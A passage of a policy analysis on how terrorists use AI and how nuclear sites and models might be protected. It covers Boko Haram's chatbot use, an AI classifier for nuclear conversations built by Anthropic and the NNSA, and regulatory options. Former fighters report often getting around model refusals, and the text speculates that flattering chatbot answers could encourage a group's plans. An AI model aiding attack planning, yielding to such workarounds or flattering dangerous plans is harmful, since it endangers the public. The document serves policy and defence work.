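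Boko Haram has two rival factions, one aligned with the Islamic State. Former members of both described using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Before an attack, they asked for help with planning, identifying captured military equipment, fixing faulty weapons and designing explosive devices. They also asked for tactical advice during attacks and used AI afterwards to review what had gone wrong. One former fighter said that the group had sent 200 men on an attack and lost 60, and that AI helped it learn that sending 20 sometimes made more sense.

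Both factions set up specialist AI units, which managed accounts and paid subscriptions, and passed the models' answers to commanders. Ordinary fighters generally had no access. Foreign jihadists came to the camps to teach selected commanders, and about 30 to 50 people attended one session. The models refused some requests about weapons and attacks, but trained users told Juelich they could often get around the refusals.

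Juelich's study is strong evidence that an organised group adopted AI, but weaker evidence of how much the group gained from it. The two factions learned from different outside contacts, so their similar accounts are harder to dismiss as one person's exaggeration. However, the interviewees were relying on memory, and nobody could compare the group's attacks with what it would have done without AI. Some said their bombs had become more powerful. AI may have been the reason, but the group was also gaining experience and had contact with foreign jihadists, whose networks have long spread weapons skills. Juelich does not claim to have measured the improvement or to have found attacks that would have been impossible without AI.

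The terrorism analyst Peter Bergen wrote in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at the US military academy at West Point, that none of this activity involved research or planning for weapons of mass destruction. However, some of Juelich's interviewees said they were open to weapons that would cause mass casualties.

### Lone attackers and small cells

In January 2025 a man set off a bomb in a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas. Police called it the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to help build an explosive device, according to *Overlooking the obvious*, a Breaking Defense opinion article by Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. The bomber may not have needed ChatGPT, since a search engine might have given him the same information.

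In May 2025 a 16-year-old in Finland wrote a manifesto with ChatGPT's help before stabbing classmates (DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?*, 2026). Researchers also believe that an al-Qaeda affiliate in Mali used AI to help modify drones. In August 2026 police in Montreal arrested a teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack and alleged that he had used AI to plan it (ICCT's *Tell me how to make a bomb*).

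By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit that works with technology companies and governments, had recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI had assisted with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence (*AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT*, 2026). The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. AI did not necessarily cause those deaths, because many of the attackers might have killed people anyway. Security agencies often don't release details of how a suspect used AI, so outsiders can seldom tell whether a model gave essential help or just answered a few questions.

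The plots and attacks that DW, Brobst and Juelich describe were all conventional. Brobst notes that no radiological or nuclear terrorist attack has ever occurred. Tech Against Terrorism's published summary does not break down its cases by weapon, and police or AI companies may know of nuclear enquiries that they have not disclosed.

Most terrorist attackers are also unlikely candidates for a nuclear plot. EU countries reported 45 terrorist attacks in 2025, and most attacks and plots involved lone actors or small cells (Europol, *EU TE SAT 2026*, 2026). A teenager acting alone with a chatbot lacks the money and colleagues that an improvised nuclear device would require. Boko Haram is closer to a plausible candidate because it has territory, income, a chain of command and foreign contacts.

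### Why groups use AI for familiar tasks

In all these cases, people used AI to do something terrorists already did. Boko Haram had made bombs and raided military bases for years before it used a chatbot. A commander can also judge advice on a familiar task, because he knows roughly what should happen and will soon see whether it does.

Three British security researchers, Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin, argued in CTC Sentinel (2026) that terrorists choose technologies that do something useful, are easy to get and use, and produce the effect the group wants. Language models are clearly easy to get and use, since they are cheap and widespread. But the researchers found limited evidence that AI had significantly improved terrorists' ability to carry out attacks, and thought it mostly made existing work more efficient. They expect that chemical, biological and radiological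 weapons will still require a great deal of skill.

Their article, published in May 2026, two months before Juelich's study, cites a view that jihadists were not using generative AI because they had no operational need for it. Juelich's interviews weaken that claim, since Boko Haram's leaders evidently saw such a need. The article's broader argument holds up better, because the group used AI to improve methods it already had.

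The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, Byman and Subrahmanian (2026) expect AI to lower barriers to propaganda, recruitment and planning but not to transform terrorism quickly. Groups usually have limited resources and prefer affordable, reliable methods such as guns, homemade bombs and vehicles, according to HSToday's *Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Terrorism by Expanding Existing Threats*. Byman and Subrahmanian add that terrorists can adapt existing technology well, as the September 11 hijackers did with airliners. They also warn that focusing on highly sophisticated AI-enabled attacks could lead people to overlook how groups use AI to sustain themselves.

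*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which covers catastrophic terrorism, is more pessimistic. It predicts that AI-assisted planning will lower barriers further as agents shorten timelines and link the stages of an attack. The evidence so far neither confirms nor refutes this, because the users Juelich interviewed describe asking a model questions and acting on the answers themselves, rather than handing a whole plot to an agent.

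### Predictions that leave out nuclear weapons

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, October 2026) examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to such an event. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack, and none about a nuclear attack.

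Casper and colleagues' omission of nuclear weapons is consistent with the view that fissile material is the bottleneck, since AI could contribute to a cyberattack without anyone having to steal fissile material. But the omission is not independent evidence for that view. The paper starts from the dangers that developers and government AI institutes already treat as credible, and secrecy makes nuclear risk the hardest for those organisations to test. Juelich also co-wrote the paper, so it should not count as a second opinion on her findings.

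If the predicted attacks happen, they will show that AI can help terrorists cause a disaster of some kind. They would be little evidence that AI can help with a nuclear device unless the attackers had overcome an obstacle that a nuclear plot also faces, such as keeping a team of specialists secret for years.

### Why a nuclear plot might not appear in the record

Serious attempts to build a nuclear device would be rare even if AI had made them more common. Bunn's pessimistic inputs imply about two attempts in the four years since ChatGPT's release, and his optimistic inputs imply probably none. Even if every group that tried had used AI, researchers would have had at most a few cases to find.

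Those cases would also be unusually hard to find. The public mostly learns about terrorists' use of AI after an attack, an arrest or a former member's account. A bombing plot may reach one of these points within weeks, but a nuclear plot could go on for years before anyone outside it noticed. A government that uncovered one might keep the details secret to protect its sources or to avoid showing others what had nearly worked. A group could also run an open model on its own computers, so the AI company would have no conversations to report.

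The lack of known nuclear cases is therefore to be expected whether or not AI has made such a plot easier. But it is evidence against AI having already set off a large wave of nuclear projects, because some of the plotters would probably have been careless enough to get caught.

A group that prefers cheap, familiar uses of AI could still use it for nuclear work, because the expensive parts of a nuclear plot come after the initial research. Using AI to read technical documents and answer questions about them costs the same whatever the subject, and a unit like Boko Haram's could start immediately with the accounts and laptops it already has.

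Experience with conventional bombs would not prepare a group for those later parts. One former fighter told Juelich that "trial and error can kill you", whereas AI gave accuracy (Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026)). His group could still test an explosive device and change it if it worked poorly, which a group with barely enough fissile metal for one device could not do.

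The study gives reason to think that terrorists can be organised enough to use AI well. Boko Haram trained people, controlled their access and kept its knowledge in a unit that could survive the loss of any one member. A group planning a nuclear device would need the same habits.

### Would AI lead more groups to try?

Some terrorist groups have long wanted nuclear weapons. Harmouch (2025) reports in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* that Osama bin Laden called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty, and that al-Qaeda publications still express a resolve to get and use them. She argues that new safe havens, weaker American intelligence and the spread of technology with both civilian and military uses are eroding the obstacles that once held such groups back. Her evidence of intent is good, but a group can repeat an ambition for decades without starting a project. Al-Qaeda has also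 bluffed. According to Bergen, bin Laden told a Pakistani nuclear scientist before the September 11 attacks that he had fissile material, which was almost certainly untrue.

AI might turn more such ambitions into attempts by making the work look easier than it is. Emily Klein, a researcher at Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, told DW that chatbots can validate people's grievances and reinforce their existing beliefs. Flattering responses about a group's technical plans could encourage its leaders in the same way. This is still speculation, as no published case shows that a chatbot's encouragement led a group to start a nuclear project.

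Fear of AI could also drive people to violence, a risk McCabe (2026) examines in *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*. This might increase the number of attackers, but people angry about AI have no obvious reason to prefer a nuclear device to simpler weapons.

The opposite effect seems more likely for most groups, because AI also improves the alternatives to a nuclear device. Brobst compares the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing with the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people, and attributes the difference largely to knowledge, planning and logistics. AI can help with all three. A group that could make its next bombing far deadlier within months would have less reason to spend years on a nuclear device that would probably never work.

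Simple weapons have often been deadlier than sophisticated ones. Bergen notes that Omar Mateen, who had no training from a terrorist group, shot and killed 49 people at an Orlando nightclub in 2016. Bruce Ivins, one of America's leading biological weapons researchers, killed five with his anthrax letters in 2001. Even the Islamic State, which at its height had some 30,000 fighters and taxed a population larger than New York City's, produced only low concentrations of mustard gas.

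Groups that insist on mass casualties might not switch to guns or truck bombs, but AI could lead them to choose biological weapons. Bergen is sceptical about past warnings of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, yet he thinks AI and synthetic biology will probably let terrorists create pathogens that earlier militants could not. He makes no similar prediction about nuclear devices. If he is right about biology, these groups would have a new reason to prefer biological weapons to a nuclear device, which requires fissile material.

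This substitution would fail for a group that wanted a nuclear weapon for its own sake. In November 2001 bin Laden claimed to have chemical and nuclear weapons "as deterrent", and truck bombs would not serve that purpose, however many he had. An apocalyptic cult might also insist on one kind of weapon. Such groups are few, but they are the most likely to persist with a nuclear project, so AI could turn most terrorists away from nuclear weapons without reducing the danger from these groups.

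Better evidence on intent would have to come from people who took part in the decisions. Researchers could ask former members of terrorist groups which weapons their leaders considered and rejected, and whether an AI model's answers influenced those decisions.

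## Where should protection go: AI models, public information or nuclear facilities?

A group planning a theft with AI would need a model that answered its questions, public information for the model to use, and a site whose defences the group could beat. AI companies can restrict the model, governments and operators can withhold the information, and operators can strengthen the site. Different people bear the costs of these measures, and some measures work only against some attackers.

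### Refusals and filtered training data

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests costs little, and the large developers already do it. But users can sometimes get around refusals, as former Boko Haram members told Juelich. A model that refuses too readily also leaves honest users, such as nuclear engineering students, without help.

Harmful questions about nuclear sites are particularly hard to tell from legitimate ones. The Frontier Model Forum points out that some knowledge in biology or chemistry is harmful by itself, whereas much of the knowledge that would help someone attack a nuclear site applies to any critical infrastructure. For example, the same question about an alarm system could come from a thief or from an engineer at a waterworks.

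Lackner and Kara still want developers to stop their models from reconstructing non-public information, such as the layout of a site. They don't think developers can block every route to that information, because nuclear sites vary so much and their security measures are often secret. A developer would have to know a site's secrets to recognise that an answer had come close to them.

A developer could also remove dangerous documents from the data before training. Even a user who disabled the model's refusals couldn't then extract facts it never learned. The Frontier Model Forum calls the effectiveness of this option "an open research question". An agent with internet access could look up the missing documents, and a model that reasons well might work out some of their contents. Filtering would have to keep the physics that reactor engineers and hospital physicists need, so it suits rare,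 specific details better than general principles.

### How Anthropic and the NNSA built a classifier

A classifier is a separate AI system that labels content, much as a spam filter labels email. In August 2025, Anthropic announced one for nuclear conversations that it had built with the NNSA, the American nuclear weapons agency, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

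The NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so neither could show the other everything it knew. According to Anthropic, NNSA staff first spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of signs that distinguish possible weapons development from discussions of nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and kept it at a classification level that let them share it with the company.

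Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. To test it, the company used example prompts from the NNSA to generate artificial ones (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). The NNSA checked the classifier's labels, Anthropic refined the classifier, and they repeated the process. This let Anthropic build the tool without learning the secrets behind the list, and let the NNSA check it without reading customers' conversations.

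In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the prompts about nuclear weapons and did not flag any harmless ones. It labeled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were dangerous, so a set of 300 would have included only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless conversations would still have a 45 percent chance of flagging none of those 80.

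Real users ask far more harmless questions than dangerous ones, so most flags could be false alarms, as in the search for disloyal employees. To take hypothetical numbers, if the classifier wrongly flagged 1 percent of 100,000 harmless conversations, it would produce 1,000 false alarms.

When Anthropic began using the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about events in the Middle East. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running, but their prompts were deliberately alarming and probably easier to catch than a careful user's questions. Anthropic says the classifier has performed well in real use but gives no error rates for that use.

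Checking only some conversations could still catch someone working on a nuclear device, because such a project would probably involve many. If Anthropic checked one conversation in ten (an invented figure) and the classifier's mistakes were independent, a user who had 20 dangerous conversations would have an 86 percent chance of being flagged at least once.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and calls the project security theatre. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. Her argument is sound for secrets, but a model might help by explaining and combining public work. The classifier also labels what the user is trying to do, and someone who asks for help with a bomb is worth investigating even if the model's answer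 is useless.

A bigger limitation is that the NNSA's list concerns weapons development. Participants in the 2025 workshops thought AI would help most with choosing a site and planning an attack on it, and someone asking for that help might never mention a weapon.

The method also depends on cooperation between a company and a government. In February 2026 President Trump ordered US agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after a dispute over safeguards on its technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). Salem reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the Department of Energy, which includes the NNSA, then began reviewing all its contracts with the company. Anthropic had promised to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, which would make the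 method less dependent on one company's relations with the US government.

### The limit that open-weight models pose

None of these safeguards is secure in an open-weight model. Lackner and Kara warn that a malicious user can easily disable its built-in safeguards. A company's classifier can't check what people ask a downloaded copy. Some developers may also leave safeguards out through haste, ignorance or malice.

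A patient group could wait until an open model was as capable as today's best commercial ones. Safeguards on commercial models therefore work best against impulsive or careless users, who are the least likely to complete a nuclear project. They can still catch an organised group that prefers convenience to secrecy, as Boko Haram apparently did when it paid for commercial accounts. They also give nuclear sites more time to prepare before everyone has the same help.

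### Should governments withhold records about nuclear sites?

Withholding information works whether an attacker uses an open model, a commercial model or no AI. The Frontier Model Forum suggests limiting the sensitive public information that models can collect and process. A plan that depends on several facts may fail if one is missing, so operators could withhold only the few details that would help an attacker most and the public least.

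Existing rules may not be designed for AI models that can combine information from many documents. According to *Why Nuclear Security Needs Information Security*, older IAEA guidance focused on keeping individual items, such as paper documents, confidential. But a hundred documents may each be harmless and still reveal something sensitive together, which an official who reviews them one at a time would miss. A regulator could instead use a model to check what a new document would reveal when combined with everything already published.

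Keeping nuclear records public lets residents object to a planned reactor, courts check whether a regulator followed the law, and engineers elsewhere learn from accidents. Secrecy can also protect bad management. NTI's *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026) cites a guard at the Nevada National Security Site who in 2017 reported sexual harassment, an assault during training and reprisals for speaking out. NTI argues that guards can't trust each other enough to defeat an attack if their own colleagues are attacking them. If managers could keep such complaints secret, they would have less reason to deal with them.

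NTI wants more openness about how well security works, but not about the details of particular sites. Governments would publish their security regulations, policies and budgets, regulators would include assessments of security performance in their annual reports, and officials would review serious incidents in public. This seems a sensible line, although some records will fall on both sides. For example, a court may need to know about a specific weakness to decide whether a plant is safe.

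Lackner and Kara say that countries may need to discuss how to balance transparency against security, but they do not recommend any particular restriction. Restrictions would protect future sites more than existing ones, because nobody can take back documents that others have already copied.

### Why most of the burden falls on nuclear security

Lackner and Kara conclude that responsibility for managing the risk will fall "disproportionately" on the nuclear security community, mainly because developers can't control open models or foresee every misuse. The Frontier Model Forum also leans towards strengthening nuclear sites, but says there is substantial uncertainty about which industry is best placed to act. Its members are AI companies, which would benefit if somebody else did the work. AI companies also paid for the workshops, but this doesn't weaken the argument about open models.

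Physical protection also works whether or not the attackers use AI.

| Does the measure hinder a group that... | uses a company's model? | runs an open model? | uses no AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and classifiers | Partly | Hardly | No |
| Filtered training data | Partly | Partly, if its developer filtered the data | No |
| Withholding site records | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Stronger protection at sites | Yes | Yes | Yes |

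Lackner and Kara advise against a fixed checklist, because AI changes too fast for one. They want each country to address physical and computer security together in its nuclear security system, and to prepare for false data and suppliers who only appear trustworthy. They also recommend regular, informal meetings where AI developers and nuclear security experts can speak without being quoted, since few people understand both fields.

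### Updating the international guidance

The IAEA's main recommendations on protecting nuclear material and sites date from 2011. They don't bind governments, but many countries base their own rules on them. At the end of 2024 an IAEA committee approved a revision of four core security publications, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank.

Much of the new wording NTI has proposed for the recommendations concerns the design basis threat, a description of the attackers a site must be able to defeat. NTI wants governments to analyse threats continuously, warn operators about changes and check how they respond. It also wants separate, more detailed IAEA guidance to set a minimum threat, including a well-placed insider, a modest group of well-armed outsiders, the two working together, drone attacks and cyberattacks. Sites would also have to prepare for plausible methods that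 no attacker has yet used. A regulator could then require protection against AI-assisted attacks before one had happened at a nuclear site.

NTI wants computer security covered throughout the recommendations, because a separate section might make it look optional. The current text mainly calls for checking whether a security system meets its specifications, but NTI recommends exercises at the most sensitive sites in which mock attackers try to defeat the real defences. A unit independent of the site's security managers would run them. Organisers could give one team a frontier model and another only ordinary tools, which would measure how much the model helps attackers against real defences without publishing anything about the site.

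These measures are expensive, and better guidance helps only if governments follow it. In the past five years, only a third of countries with nuclear material or facilities have asked the IAEA to review their physical protection. The recommendations also concern peaceful nuclear activities, while most of the world's highly enriched uranium is in weapons or available for them. Money may be hard to find because, as the Lowy Institute observes, politicians lose interest when nuclear security succeeds and nothing happens.

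### Removing the material

Removing weapons-usable material from a site prevents its theft from there, even by a group with AI help. Yet no version of the IAEA's recommendations has covered reducing stocks or the number of sites that hold them. NTI wants the new version to recommend that governments keep the number of sites, the number of shipments and the total amount of material as low as their needs allow. Governments would also regularly review each site and remove the material if the benefits of keeping it there did not outweigh the risks.

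Removal is especially useful if AI makes it easier to pick a weak target. In the earlier example of ten sites, using AI to find the weak one raised a group's chance of success from 0.19 to 1 percent. If the government emptied that site, the chance would be 0.1 percent with or without AI. This would cut the chance by about half for a group that chose at random and by nine-tenths for one that used AI. Strengthening the weak site to match the others would have the same effect, but only as long as the funding continued.

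More than 20 countries have pledged to minimise civilian highly enriched uranium, and two of them, Nigeria and Poland, have since eliminated theirs. NTI argues that protecting fewer places gives better security for less money. But removing the uranium requires the owner's consent, and a reactor may have to switch to another fuel first. The material is also exposed in transit, and it remains a risk at its destination unless somebody dilutes it. Nuclear-armed states are unlikely to give up their military stocks to prevent theft.

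### The Asilomar principles

In April 2026 more than 100 experts from governments, universities, American national laboratories and AI companies met at Asilomar, in California, to discuss how AI relates to nuclear and biological weapons. Biologists held a famous conference there in 1975 on the risks of recombinant DNA, then a new technology. In June 2026 the organisers of the AI meeting published seven principles in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026).

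Two of the principles are directly relevant to an improvised nuclear device. The fourth gives AI developers a special responsibility to assess new capabilities before release, consider whether they lower practical barriers to building or using weapons, and support stronger oversight as the risks increase. Under the seventh, nuclear and biological facilities should become more resilient against AI-enhanced attacks, including attempts to steal material. The others concern human survival, human control of nuclear weapons, nonproliferation, the use of AI in monitoring, and the inclusion of all countries.

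Although the principles use the word "must", they are not binding. Only the conference secretariat adopted them, and they set no thresholds, deadlines or penalties. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) reports that several leading AI companies and some states have endorsed the need to continue the Asilomar process, which is a much smaller commitment than accepting the principles. Formal diplomacy has produced even less. The 2026 review conference of the nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document, and negotiators had already removed all mention of AI from the draft.

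Shaw, Herzog and Potter also doubt that terrorists should be the main concern. They accept that the fear of a "bomb in a cave" is legitimate, but think governments and companies should pay more attention to how AI might help technically advanced states or affect decisions to use nuclear weapons.

### Who should pay, and who should decide?

The Asilomar organisers want AI companies to accept legal and financial obligations that reflect the danger. Lackner and Kara expect nuclear regulators and operators to do most of the work, and their costs are usually passed on to taxpayers or electricity customers. A country with a single research reactor might therefore have to pay for better security because of models that companies abroad built and profited from. That is a good argument for making developers contribute, as they would under Pan and Cheng's proposed tax. But sites also need protection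 from thieves who don't use AI, and governments were responsible for providing it long before these companies existed. During the Nuclear Security Summits, governments' pledges steadily increased the IAEA's security funding, according to The Foreign Service Journal.

The organisers also disagree with leaving decisions about models to the companies alone. In *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that Anthropic restricted public access to a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws, but write that the industry has often not restricted commercially valuable models. They propose a permanent forum where developers and outside security experts would jointly decide which capabilities need closer scrutiny or limits. Companies usually see a new capability first, but weapons experts are better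 able to judge whether it matters.

Such a forum could work for models, provided that companies accepted its decisions even when they were costly. It could not decide how many guards a site needs or whether a country should give up its uranium. Developers could help pay for either, but the state that controls the material would have to agree.
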